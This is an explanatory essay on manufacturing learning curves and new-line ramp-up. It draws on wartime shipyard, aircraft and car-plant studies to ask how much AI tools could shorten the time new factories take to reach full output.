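# Whether AI could shorten the learning curves of new production lines

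## What a learning curve is and how a new production line ramps up

In manufacturing, a learning curve shows how the labour or cost needed to make each unit of a product falls as the total number made grows. Costs often fall by roughly the same percentage each time that total doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. Learning curves matter most to new factories, where the first aircraft, chips or battery cells from a line are expensive and often faulty. The ramp-up, the period before the line delivers good units at the planned rate, can last months or years.

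Artificial intelligence might shorten a new line's learning curve. Engineers can simulate a line before building it, software can pick the most informative experiments, and a company can pass what one plant has learned to the next. How much time this would save depends on why costs fall and on how much of the fall requires physical trials run one after another.

### Wright's finding and the formula

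The law takes its name from T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* in 1936. Wright plotted the cost of an airplane, and the components of that cost, against the airplane's place in the production sequence. The curve dropped steeply and then levelled off on ordinary axes, and looked like a straight line on logarithmic ones. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright had little data even after years of collecting it, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

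A straight line on logarithmic axes corresponds to a power law:

cost of a unit = first-unit cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output, or experience, is the number of units produced so far, including the current one. The learning exponent b determines how steeply unit cost falls as cumulative output grows. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), which is called the progress ratio. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 80 percent as a typical reported value, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that ratio, the 200th unit costs 80 percent as much as the 100th. A lower progress ratio means faster progress.

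Some published ratios describe the average cost of all units so far, and others describe the cost of a single unit. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) recounts that Wright's own formula used the average, while J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War aircraft data, applied it to the single unit. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the cost guide from GAO, the US congressional auditor, gives an example of the averaging version. If the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the ratio is 90 percent, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Because the average includes the expensive early units, the newest unit on a long run at 80 percent costs only about two-thirds of the average. The single-unit version is therefore the better guide to what a line can do at a given moment.

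Labour and total cost also follow different curves. Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* put the fall in labour hours at 10 to 15 percent per doubling and called this the "learning curve", using "experience curve" for a company's overall costs. His firm, the Boston Consulting Group, asserted that overall costs fell by 20 to 30 percent per doubling, without limit. Airframes fit that claim badly. By Mishina's figures, labour hours per airframe at Boeing's wartime B-17 plant fell by almost nine-tenths while the price to the government fell by two-fifths. The slope of the curve also depends on the type of work. A 1952 study by W. Z. Hirsch, which Colasuonno summarises, found average progress ratios of 87.1 percent for machining and 75.4 percent for assembly. A machine tool cuts its thousandth part at the same pace as its first unless someone changes the settings, so a highly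 automated line may well have a flatter curve than the old airframe plants.

The curve does not by itself prove that anyone learned anything. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call it a learning curve, and that only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously learning by the organisation. Wright mentioned workers' growing proficiency, but also that machine set-up time was spread over more airplanes, which is an ordinary economy of scale. When a plant's output grows every month, its experience and its rate of output rise together, and it is rarely possible to tell from statistics alone which of them lowered the cost.

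The formula gives only rough forecasts. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) cites errors of about 25 percent either way when estimators project the costs of later lots from early ones, even under optimal conditions. The main reason is that real curves often bend on logarithmic axes over a product's life. Using a manufacturer's own data helps surprisingly little. Colasuonno reports that in Armen Alchian's study of airframes, industry-wide curves missed by 25 percent on average over the first thousand aircraft, and curves fitted to a manufacturer's own past missed by 22 percent. If an AI tool cut a new line's costs by 10 percent, its users could not distinguish the saving from forecast error unless they had a comparable line without the tool.

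### From units to months

On an 80 percent curve, a product whose first unit costs $100,000 will cost $80,000 at unit 2, $64,000 at unit 4 and $51,200 at unit 8. Unit 100 is 6.6 doublings beyond unit 1 and costs $100,000 × 100^(−0.322), or about $22,700. Unit 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings beyond unit 1 and costs about $10,800. The unit cost therefore falls by about $77,000 over the first hundred units, but by only another $12,000 over the next nine hundred.

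There is no calendar in any of this. To get one, add a rate of output:

| Unit | Cost of that unit | Date at 10 units a month | Date at 100 units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $22,700 | month 10 | month 1 |
| 200 | $18,200 | month 20 | month 2 |
| 400 | $14,500 | month 40 | month 4 |
| 1,000 | $10,800 | month 100 | month 10 |

When a line's output rate is constant, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before, so costs seem to stall even though the learning curve's exponent has not changed. If the output rate grows by a constant percentage each year, the doublings eventually come at even intervals and cost falls by a constant percentage a year. For instance, when cumulative output doubles every year, an 80 percent curve looks exactly like a cost that falls 20 percent a year regardless of output.

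Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested forecasts on 51 products and technologies. For many of them, cumulative output had grown so smoothly that experience and a plain trend over time predicted costs about equally well. If costs fall because a plant makes more units, it can learn sooner by producing faster. If they fall because engineers work problems out over months, which Mishina calls "learning by thinking", extra units add little. Most historical series can't be used to tell which of these caused the fall.

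### How a new line starts up

*Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production*, a white paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and RWTH Aachen University, describes the stages a battery-cell factory goes through. Contractors install and connect the machines. Engineers then make the first trial batches, called the pre-series, to test materials and settings, often on a pilot line elsewhere. Next, the factory makes the zero series on the real line under real production conditions to find out whether the product and process are mature enough for customers. Passing this test, called qualification, brings approval for the start of production. Volume then rises until the line reaches its planned output, when ramp-up ends and steady series production begins. Real ramps have setbacks that the smooth curves in idealised drawings leave out.

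At the start, yield (the share of units started that come out good) is low, machines run below their design speed and stop often, and staff spend hours on rework (repairing units that failed inspection). Because these losses multiply, a line that runs for 60 percent of its scheduled hours, at 70 percent of its design speed, with a yield of 75 percent, delivers only about 32 percent of its rated output. In battery plants, according to Fraunhofer, scrap rates of 15 to 30 percent are common in the first years, and the rate is still about 10 percent after five years. Each percentage point of scrap costs a plant with a capacity of 40 gigawatt-hours a year roughly €10 million annually. The start of production typically slips by three to nine months, and each day of delay costs about €1.1 million in lost profit.

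Part of the scrap comes from the number of production steps. A car battery cell can take up to 140, and if each step spoiled one cell in 200, independently of the others, about half the cells would fail. Defects in electrode production also sometimes go unnoticed until formation, when the finished cell is first charged, and by then the line may have made many more cells with the same defect.

New production lines can have low yields even though the process usually worked in the laboratory. In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu (2004) trace these low yields to the gap between the recipe, the written specification of the process, and what people and machines actually do in volume production. Highly trained staff develop the recipe in small batches on sophisticated equipment. An ordinary workforce then has to follow it on machines that often cannot stay within the tolerances.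 Terwiesch and Xu define learning as the closing of this gap. They treat changes to the recipe separately, because a better recipe may help in the long run but makes part of what the staff have just learned irrelevant.

Learning also competes with production for the same machines. In an earlier model by Terwiesch and Bohn, *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, experiments reduce saleable output just when selling prices are high, even though early learning is worth more than late learning. Running faster also produces more defects in the model, so a plant in ramp-up cannot simply speed up to gain experience.

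### What it would mean to compress the curve

People who talk of compressing a learning curve may have any of three changes in mind, and each affects a different quantity.

One is a lower first-unit cost, which better planning, better tooling or finding faults in advance could achieve without changing b. Halving the first-unit cost in the example above would bring the line to $10,800 at about unit 116 instead of unit 1,000. In practice b may change too. According to a Boeing study that Colasuonno describes, intense planning and tooling also flatten the later slope, since less remains to improve.

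A line can also start at a lower cost because its owner has made similar things before. The Stanford Research Institute wrote this as cost = a × (B + x)^(−b), where x is the line's own cumulative output, a is what the first unit would have cost with no earlier experience, and B is the earlier experience, expressed as a number of units. With a B of 100, the first unit in the example costs about $22,600 rather than $100,000. By unit 1,000 the saving has shrunk to 3 percent, so earlier experience lowers costs mainly during the ramp-up. Estimators found B hard to determine for new programmes, and Colasuonno cites two writers who say the formula was no longer used or had never been used much.

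Compression can also mean that cost falls faster with each unit made, which corresponds to a larger b. Staff would have to learn more from each unit, perhaps through better measurement or better-chosen experiments. At a progress ratio of 75 percent, unit 1,000 costs about $5,700, compared with $10,800 at 80 percent, and the line reaches $10,800 at around unit 210. Unlike the advantage from a head start, this one grows as output accumulates.

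The line could also go through the same learning in fewer months. First-unit cost and b would stay the same, but the units or the learning cycles would come sooner. A learning cycle is one round of making a change, running it physically, measuring the result and deciding what to change next. Raising output from 100 to 200 units a month would bring the $10,800 unit forward from month 10 to month 5, provided that defects do not rise with speed and that learning depends on units made rather than months elapsed. Companies tend to state their targets as dates, which a learning curve can give only when combined with a rate of output. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in December 2026 to expect a useful Optimus humanoid robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

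AI could plausibly contribute to all of these, but it is less clear how much it could help with the physical work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chipmaking, where NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys reported speeding up certain computations for lithography masks, the templates that carry a chip's pattern, by roughly 40 to 60 times. Faster mask computation does not shorten the processing of the wafer itself, which took about 12 weeks on average according to a 2021 industry account, and 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes. An engineer who has to see finished wafers before choosing the next change therefore gets about four rounds a year, however quickly a computer analyses each one. The question is how far AI can lower a new line's starting cost, raise its learning exponent, or cut the number and length of its learning cycles, and how much of the ramp-up would still consist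 of physical trials that have to be run one after another.

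## How much of the wartime fall in costs came from experience

Archival research since the 1990s has reduced, but not eliminated, the share of the wartime fall in costs that economists can safely attribute to experience. Much of the evidence for learning curves comes from American factories and shipyards in the Second World War, which went from first unit to mass output within two or three years. Economists long treated them as the clearest cases of learning by doing, in which a plant gets better at making a product because it has already made a lot of it. If experience explained the whole fall, a new line would have to make the units before its costs could fall, and AI could do little to speed that up.

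### The Liberty ships

The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a standard welded cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 of them, counting tankers and other variants, and output per worker rose by about 40 percent a year for three years. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping used monthly deliveries from fifteen of the yards to fit an equation relating output to labour hours, calendar time, the yard's cumulative output and the number of berths where it assembled hulls. Each doubling of cumulative output went with 11 to 34 percent more output from the same labour and berths, while calendar time made no significant difference. Rapping urged "extreme caution" in reading the results. Later economists mostly ignored the warning, and the growth theorist Robert Lucas praised the "cleanness of the experiment".

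Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records that Rapping had not had. The records mainly cover Calship, a Los Angeles yard that spent 1.73 million labour hours and 273 days on its first Liberty ship and about 475,000 hours and 48 days on its 336th and last. Rapping had measured capital by the number of berths, which hardly changed over time at any one yard. But the berths and their original facilities made up only a third of the investment at Calship. The Maritime Commission, the government agency in charge, approved a larger prefabrication plant and automatic welding after the yard had laid 19 keels, and bigger cranes after 50.

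Investment and cumulative output therefore rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to Calship alone, the exponent on cumulative output was 0.30. Replacing output with cumulative investment gave an exponent of 0.34. New orders seem to have prompted the investment, rather than managers learning from the early ships what equipment they needed. Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942, the day the Commission approved the new prefabrication buildings, and one for 60 more on 16 June, the day it approved the cranes. The Commission placed the orders because of Pearl Harbor and heavy losses to torpedoes.

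The yards were also unfinished when they laid their first keels. In January 1942, the yard at South Portland, Maine, was building four ships with three of its planned seven cranes working, and crews were assembling two of the ships largely by manual welding. Thompson attributes the whole 45 percent fall in hours over Calship's first twenty ships to the unfinished yard.

Some of the gain in speed came from lower quality. On 16 January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, one day old, broke in two at its dock in calm water. By June 1946, 103 Liberty vessels had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had suffered lesser ones. Some welders on bonus pay had filled joints with loose pieces of iron and welded over the top. At Calship, the predicted chance of a fracture rose from zero to almost a third as direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000. Design changes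 in spring 1943 then cut it to about a tenth. Thompson converted the damage into labour hours and found that it never exceeded 3 percent of the hours the first ship had needed. Lower quality therefore explains little of the gain, though the fractures show that labour hours alone are an incomplete measure of a production ramp.

Thompson attributed all but 5 to 10 percent of the wartime fall in costs to capital, quality, the unfinished yard, employment and the number of shifts, and concluded that there was no room for learning by doing.

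That conclusion is stronger than the method can support. A learning curve drawn through Calship's first and last Liberty ships predicts a 49 percent fall in hours over the first twenty ships, so experience explains the early drop about as well as missing cranes do. The estimate for capital has a similar weakness. To deal with errors in the investment series, Thompson used only the part of it that cumulative output and keel dates could predict, which assumes that experience has no separate effect on hours. Thompson's estimate was that 1 percent more capital cut hours per ship by 1.6 percent, about five times the effect that economists normally assume. Some of that effect is probably due to learning. In the journal article of the same title, Thompson (2001) is more cautious, finding that estimates of the learning rate are "sensitive" to the new capital data and that yards achieved part of the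 measured gain at the expense of quality.

### Why the cause of a learning curve is hard to identify

Calship is one example of a general problem. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain it with a small model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose that cost depends on both experience and the calendar:

cost = constant × (cumulative output)^(−b) × e^(−at)

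Here b is the true learning exponent and a is the rate at which cost would fall even if the plant's experience stood still, for instance because suppliers improve. Suppose also that demand grows at a rate d for outside reasons, and by a further ε percent for every 1 percent fall in price. If output grows steadily, anyone who plots cost against cumulative output in the usual way will find

fitted exponent = (a + b × d) / (d + a × ε)

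This equals b if a is zero, but in general it does not. For example, a product with no learning has b = 0. If its cost falls 5 percent a year for outside reasons, demand grows 10 percent a year, and ε is 1, the lower cost adds another 5 percent a year to sales. Experience then grows by 15 percent a year, and the fitted exponent is 5/15, or 0.33. This gives almost exactly the classic 80 percent curve, even though none of the fall in cost came from experience.

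Adding a time trend to the equation usually fails to separate the effect of experience from that of time. The two rise together when output grows steadily, and adding up production to measure experience smooths out the monthly ups and downs that might have distinguished them. In Nordhaus's own data, some exponents changed by more than a factor of ten when he added a time trend. Even at a single car plant, where Levitt, List and Syverson studied defects, weekly data gave experience and time effects of opposite sign, and the problem went away only with daily data.

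A government in a hurry also gives orders to the plants it expects to deliver, so the more productive plants accumulate more experience. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found clear signs of this in wartime aircraft production. The production lines with the most cumulative output by May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. In a standard learning-curve regression, lines with more experience had been ahead throughout the previous year and, if anything, their lead shrank afterwards, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experience had made them more productive.

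### Separating experience from time

War production partly solves the problem of separating the effect of experience from those of demand and time, and Lafond and colleagues used it on a much larger scale than anyone before them. Battlefield needs drove demand, so a fall in the price of a tank did little to raise the number of tanks ordered. The official criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but by March 1942 there were three criteria, with speed of delivery first, and price was no longer among them. Production also surged, levelled off and then dropped, so experience did not grow at a steady rate over time. The correlations between time, output and experience ranged from roughly 50 to 90 percent, compared with more than 90 percent in a well-known study of the chemical industry. These correlations are still high, but low enough to get usable estimates by analysing many products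 together.

They assembled three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, 23 for products from Ford's archives and 5 for ships. The second combines production records for 523 military products with an early and a late unit cost for each, taken from a formerly secret handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third contains price indices for army contracts.

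| Data | b with experience alone | b with a time trend added | Fall in cost from ten times the experience, time held fixed | Share of the actual fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 0.25 | 0.22 | 39% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.10 | 0.055 | 12% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 army branches | 0.19 | 0.11 | 22% | 54% |

Overall, Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to time. Once the equation includes both, the current rate of output makes almost no difference, which counts against ordinary economies of scale as the main explanation. The labour result is the most robust of the three. The contract-price result is fragile, because the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend. The split also depends on guesses about how much of each product had been made before the war, though the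 share due to time stays below about 70 percent under plausible guesses.

The gap between the top row and the other two matters for anyone forecasting a new factory's costs. When experience is the only explanatory variable and each product has its own starting level, the labour series give an exponent of 0.33, which matches Wright's 80 percent curve. Total unit costs across a broad range of goods fell far less with experience. Their exponent was 0.055, so a plant that doubled its experience would cut its unit costs by only 4 percent. Part of the difference arises because aircraft, which were improving unusually fast, dominate the labour series. Capital may also have replaced labour, which would reduce hours more than total cost.

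The time trend must mostly reflect things that got better month by month inside the war plants and their suppliers, because it is too steep to be general technical progress that would have happened anyway. In the labour series it amounts to more than 2 percent a month, and no economy improves that fast. American manufacturing as a whole was getting less efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that the sector's total factor productivity, its output per unit of labour and capital combined, fell 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944. Equipment arriving in stages, as at Calship, is a likely contributor to the trend, but Lafond and colleagues had no plant-level capital data to check this.

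The half credited to experience is also a mixture, because it covers anything that grew along with a product's cumulative output, including research and development, for which no monthly figures by product exist. So the split shows that something tied to each product's own output accounted for about half of the fall in costs, but not how much of that came from workers and managers learning by making units.

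Some products differed widely from the averages. The price index for the Quartermaster, the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, rose during the war, and Lafond and colleagues left it out of their main estimate. Industry had already been making such goods in quantity for years. Exponents for individual plants and vehicles also vary widely, partly because the data series are short. A 1945 study of shipyards by Searle found that the rate of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management strongly affected the rate.

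### What happened when production fell

If experience lowers costs, a plant should keep improving after its monthly output drops, only more slowly. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and cut back sharply by the following spring. Monthly output never returned to its peak, yet hours per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. The hours lie close to a straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic axes. This makes it hard to argue that hours fell only because Ford was producing on a larger scale. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that hours fell simply as time passed, since time and cumulative output increased together.

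According to Mishina, deliveries from Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle peaked at 362 aircraft in March 1944. Labour per airframe continued its long fall until August, when it reached 15,316 hours. By December, when Boeing delivered only 100 aircraft, it had risen 39 percent to 21,357 hours. A learning curve cannot account for this increase, because cumulative output had risen every month.

Mishina also examined the usual explanations for the earlier fall. Boeing had equipped the plant to make 75 bombers a month, and nearly all the equipment was in place by the end of 1942. The number of direct workers levelled off at around 17,000, and their average skill declined as experienced men enlisted or became supervisors and newcomers replaced them. There were hundreds of design changes, but most added armament and made the aircraft harder to build.

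Boeing did change how it organised the work. It divided the airframe into more and smaller subassemblies, so that more people could work on one aircraft without getting in each other's way. Templates and clearer procedures reduced the number of parts that did not fit, which reduced rework at assembly. The production planning and control staff grew from 200 people in 1939 to almost 3,000 by January 1945, some of whom worked on the newer B-29. The average time an airframe spent in the plant fell from a month and a half in late 1942 to about two weeks in 1944.

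Mishina tested this account by measuring experience as the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. This measure fitted the labour hours better than cumulative output did, and cumulative output had no detectable effect when the equation included both. Mishina called this pattern "learning by stretching", because the plant improved when its managers had to get more out of it than ever before, while repeating a rate they had already mastered added little.

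The evidence comes from one plant over 40 months, and the test depends on the last few. While output was growing, the record production rate and the current rate were nearly always the same, so their effects could be separated only during the cutback. Boeing was also converting the plant to the B-29 then, and Mishina concedes that the confusion may have hidden further learning. Lafond and colleagues report that the B-17 result does not generalise in their data, and their 152 series deserve more weight as statistical evidence. Mishina's history of the plant is still valuable because it identifies changes that a count of finished aircraft cannot show.

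### Plants that ran short of capacity

Ilzetzki's data from 61 aircraft plants support something close to Mishina's explanation. To separate the effect of experience from that of plant quality, Ilzetzki needed changes in demand unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing, and used those that came from military strategy. When the armed forces decided they needed more bombers and fewer trainers, bomber lines got busier whether or not they had performed well. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each line's orders from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft.

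A 1 percent increase in demand, measured this way, raised output per labour hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Extra capital and longer hours do not explain the gain, because output per unit of labour and floor space combined rose by a similar amount, even after Ilzetzki adjusted for plants running more shifts.

Plants that were already using their equipment most intensively at the start of the war gained 60 percent more in labour productivity than other plants did from the same increase in demand, and twice as much in total factor productivity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with no idle machines to switch on has to find a better way of working to meet a new order.

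Much of what these plants did was not new. Car makers had used assembly lines for decades, while aircraft firms still built largely by hand because line methods cost too much at peacetime volumes. Ilzetzki has suggestive evidence that high demand led plants to adopt these methods mainly where capacity was tight. Unlike plants with slack, the tight plants also moved about 10 percent of their production hours to outside feeder plants within six months of an increase in demand. They also limited absenteeism better than plants with slack did.

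Ilzetzki could not assign tight capacity at random, and the plants with tight capacity were older on average, though allowing for age did not weaken the result. The study also does not reject learning by doing, because current and cumulative output move together too closely to test one cleanly against the other. Chodorow-Reich (2021), commenting on an earlier version in *Discussion*, noted that very tight labour markets are rare. A battery plant opening in a normal year would face less pressure than a bomber plant in 1943, so it might improve less.

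### What AI could do before the units exist

Together, the wartime studies suggest that cumulative output is partly a stand-in for investment, redesign and management effort, which tend to grow with output because firms spend money on products they expect to make a lot of. The same thing happens in peacetime. Thompson's working paper cites a study by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen of more than a thousand products at a large chemical company, in which differences in research on the production process accounted for most of the differences in learning rates. The company gave more of this research to products with high past output, because that predicted high future output and so a better return. A plot of cost against cumulative output would have shown a learning curve, although much of the improvement came from chemists working on the process.

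An engineering team with good AI tools could plan subassemblies, check whether parts will fit and look for bottlenecks before the line opens or during its first weeks, when companies normally have too few engineers to do this. AI may also help where the better method is already known. The aircraft firms knew about assembly lines but judged them too expensive for the volumes they had. If AI makes it cheaper to redesign a line, such changes become worthwhile at lower volumes, and a plant might make them before a shortage of capacity forces it to.

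The wartime figures do not measure how large this opening is. Lafond and colleagues attribute 33 to 60 percent of the fall to time, but AI could not necessarily deliver all of that early, because some of it was probably construction and the delivery of machines. The rest may include research and better planning, which AI might be able to speed up. The labour series support a learning exponent of about 0.2 even after accounting for the time trend, and until someone shows otherwise, a forecaster should assume that a good part of that learning requires making the product.

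Work that doesn't depend on having built earlier units may still have to wait for equipment. Admiral Vickery of the Maritime Commission told Congress in 1942 that it took about a year to put in a shipyard "and get really producing". The South Portland yard laid its first keel in September 1941. Even with a perfect plan on that day, it would still have had only three working cranes in January 1942.

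## What workers and managers learn in a new line's first months

People build much of what they learn in a new line's first months into the line itself by rearranging tools, changing steps and correcting machines. Relatively little of it is known only to the workers who noticed the problems. The best evidence comes from a car assembly plant where defects fell while the equipment, unlike that of the wartime shipyards, stayed the same.

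### A car plant that started over

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) followed the plant through one model year, from August to July, in which it made nearly 200,000 cars. The carmaker had just given the car its first major redesign in six model years. It had also rearranged the assembly line, invested heavily in equipment and organised the workers into teams that shared a group of tasks. The layout and tooling stayed fixed all year, so late-arriving equipment cannot explain the fall in defects.

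The plant's software recorded several hundred operations on each car, down to the torque of a wrench on a bolt, and logged the ones that went wrong. Levitt and colleagues counted these defects, some of which workers corrected further down the line. They did not use cost, because it depended heavily on line speed, which varied with demand and holidays.

In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. The learning exponent b was about 0.3, so each doubling of cumulative output cut defects per car by roughly 19 percent, and each tenfold increase halved them. Defects fell quickly at first mainly because cumulative output rose a hundredfold in those eight weeks, which at this exponent would cut them from 70 to about 18 per car.

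Inspectors checked 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day, and the cars' fault scores fell by about 70 percent in the first eight to ten weeks. The decline in problems that workers reported over the year was therefore probably not just a change in reporting. The most serious faults declined fastest, which suggests that people were choosing which to fix first.

Time alone did not reduce defects at the car plant. When Levitt and colleagues added a time trend, it pointed slightly towards more defects in both the weekly and the daily data. They suggest that knowledge may have been fading, and estimate that the plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its accumulated experience each week, which new production had to replace. In the wartime data, by contrast, Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in costs to time. One likely reason for the difference is that the car plant, unlike some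 wartime producers, was not still waiting for equipment such as cranes.

The link between defects and cumulative output may be indirect. Levitt and colleagues point out that if managers first devote much of a line's time to solving problems and then raise output, defects will fall as cumulative output grows, even if the problem-solving is the real cause. In that case, a plant that solved problems faster could reduce its defects after building fewer cars.

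### Where the knowledge ended up

Seven weeks into production, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had prepared by watching the first shift at their stations for one week. The second shift started with a lower defect rate than the first shift had at the time, and over the year it averaged 5 to 10 percent fewer defects. If the earlier improvement had consisted of skills that the first-shift workers had built up, the newcomers should have started with many defects and worked their way down. They were probably less experienced, too. Syverson says in an article by Chicago Booth, his business school, that seniority largely decides who works which shift and that most of the experienced workers choose the first.

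So most of the knowledge must have been in what the two shifts shared, such as the machines, the layout, the procedures and the management. Levitt and colleagues cannot rule out that the first shift passed on everything it knew in a week, but that would not explain why the second shift's defect rate was lower than the first's. The comparison makes the second shift look slightly better than it was. First-shift defects were about 15 percent higher than expected during the three weeks while the second shift was building up, possibly because managers had turned their attention to the new shift.

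New versions of the car had the opposite effect. The plant began making a second model on the same platform 17 weeks after the first, and a third model 13 weeks after that. By the time the second arrived, defects on the first had fallen by 85 percent. The second still started with far more defects than the first had at that point, and took four weeks to come down to the same level. The third did not reach that level that year. Over the last 12 weeks it averaged about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 on each of the others.

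By then the workers and managers had months of practice and the tools had been in use for months, so much of what people had learned must have been specific to the parts and steps of one car. Some of it did carry over, since the second model started with fewer defects than the first had. But the new models also took effort away from the first. Defects on the first model rose by almost 30 percent during the ramp-up of the third, a specialised version of the first.

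Absences provide another test of whether workers held the knowledge. If they did, defects should have jumped when many were absent. Levitt and colleagues estimate that keeping absences at the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced average defects by only about 1 percent.

A fifth of the stations on the line also caused over 80 percent of the defects. Stations that did badly on the first shift tended to do badly on the second, when different people worked there, so the cause was more likely to be the tool, the task or the incoming part than the worker. Just over half of the stations in the worst fifth early in the year were still there at the end, although their defects had fallen by about the same percentage as the other stations'. From the start, the plant's software had recorded where defects occurred, but this was evidently not enough, because someone still had to find out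 why they occurred and change the station.

When a team had trouble with an operation, its members wrote the problem on a whiteboard. Managers visited each team about every two weeks, and together they decided which problems they could fix at a reasonable cost. According to Chicago Booth, the fixes included moving tools at a workstation and regrouping the sequence of operations. These changes helped anyone who later worked at that station, even if they had never encountered the problem. In the published study, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) conclude that plant workers were an important "conduit" for the knowledge but did not retain most of it.

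Visits every two weeks allowed only about four rounds in the eight weeks when defects fell from 70 to 20, though teams presumably fixed small problems themselves between visits. The interval probably reflects how busy the managers were, since moving a tool rack does not take two weeks. AI could help by matching each complaint to the station's defect records and proposing a remedy the same day. Other industries may benefit less. The study covers one plant that assembled a fairly familiar product, whereas a battery or chip maker may have to wait for a long physical process to finish before it can tell whether a remedy worked.

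### Why problems appear only when the line runs

The defect counts at the car plant do not show what each problem was or why nobody had prevented it. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, examined both questions for two machines that a computer maker had developed for its own factories. One used a laser to inspect the dots of solder paste on a circuit board. The other, a robot arm with a camera, placed components on the dots. After installation, users ran into 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and that engineers had diagnosed by the time of the study. Of these, 22 had surprised both the users and the developers.

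In one case, the placing machine sometimes failed to find its position on the board. It located itself by looking for metal patterns against the background colour. This had worked well in the laboratory on green sample boards from the factory, but some of the factory's boards were light yellow, and the camera could not pick out the patterns against yellow. The factory staff knew that board colours varied but had not mentioned it because they did not know it mattered, and the developers had not thought to ask.

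In another case, components slid sideways as the robot arm pressed them down. The developers had used adhesive tape instead of solder paste in the laboratory to avoid the cost of complying with rules on hazardous materials. Dabs of solder paste are mound-shaped and firm enough to push a component aside if its legs land on the slope.

Von Hippel and Tyre then asked whether the information needed to prevent each surprise had existed while the developers were designing the machine:

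| Where the information was | Surprises |
|---|---|
| In the factory, but unknown to the developers | 5 |
| Already known to the developers, who did not see its relevance | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: users created it by working with the machine | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: others created it by changing another part of the process | 2 |

The developers could in principle have foreseen 15 of the 22 problems, but this would have been hard because a circuit board has a weight, a stiffness, a chemical composition and many other properties, any of which might affect a new machine. The board's colour mattered only once the developers decided to use a camera, and yellow was a problem only because of the camera and lighting they chose. Running the machine in the factory reveals which properties matter, because something visibly fails wherever the machine and its surroundings do not fit. Von Hippel and Tyre call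 this "interference finding". Within a month of installation, users noticed most of the misfits that had existed from the start, which would produce a learning curve that is steep at first and then flattens.

The other seven problems did not exist yet. Operators of the placing machine, for example, found that they had to adjust component positions very often. The quickest way was an obscure command several layers down in a menu, so they asked for a more convenient one. The inspection machine's readings suddenly became unreliable after engineers elsewhere in the process thinned the plastic film on the boards for unrelated reasons. The laser was then passing through the film and reflecting off metal inside the board.

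The figure of 15 in 22 probably overstates what better foresight could achieve. It comes from two machines at one company, and von Hippel and Tyre classified the problems after engineers had diagnosed them, when the relevant fact was easy to pick out. Still, ten of the surprises arose because developers had a fact and missed its consequence, and an AI system could check far more combinations of facts than a design team has time for. To anticipate the yellow boards, the system would have had to ask the factory how much its boards varied, because deeper analysis of the green samples would not have helped.

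After a failure was noticed, engineers still had to investigate it. In a second paper on the same 27 problems, *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) counted 61 times that engineers moved their work between the laboratory and the plant, driving two to three hours each time. On 87 percent of these visits, they mainly needed to observe or test something on the spot, rather than work out ideas with other people. They understood only 2 of the 27 problems without seeing the machine.

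When users complained that the placing machine was drifting out of position, the engineer concluded over the telephone that they must be programming it wrongly. He then visited the plant and immediately saw that two screws on the camera head had come loose. The users could easily have checked the screws if anyone had known to ask. Another engineer moved between the plant and the laboratory seven times before tracing a similar drift in the inspection machine to a worn coupling.

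Cameras, remote access and AI with access to the machine's design could make many of these journeys unnecessary today. A system with a view of the camera head might well have detected the loose screws. But the coupling was inside the machine, and someone had to take the machine apart to confirm that the coupling was worn.

### Learning from output and learning from projects

Researchers separate autonomous learning, which comes with ordinary production, from deliberate or "induced" learning, which comes from activities meant to improve the process, such as experiments, engineering work and training. According to Lapré's *Inside the Learning Curve* (2011), F. Levy introduced the distinction in 1965, and J. M. Dutton and A. Thomas developed it in a 1984 review of more than 100 learning curves. The car plant relied on both, since ordinary production exposed the problems and managers then set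 aside time to fix them.

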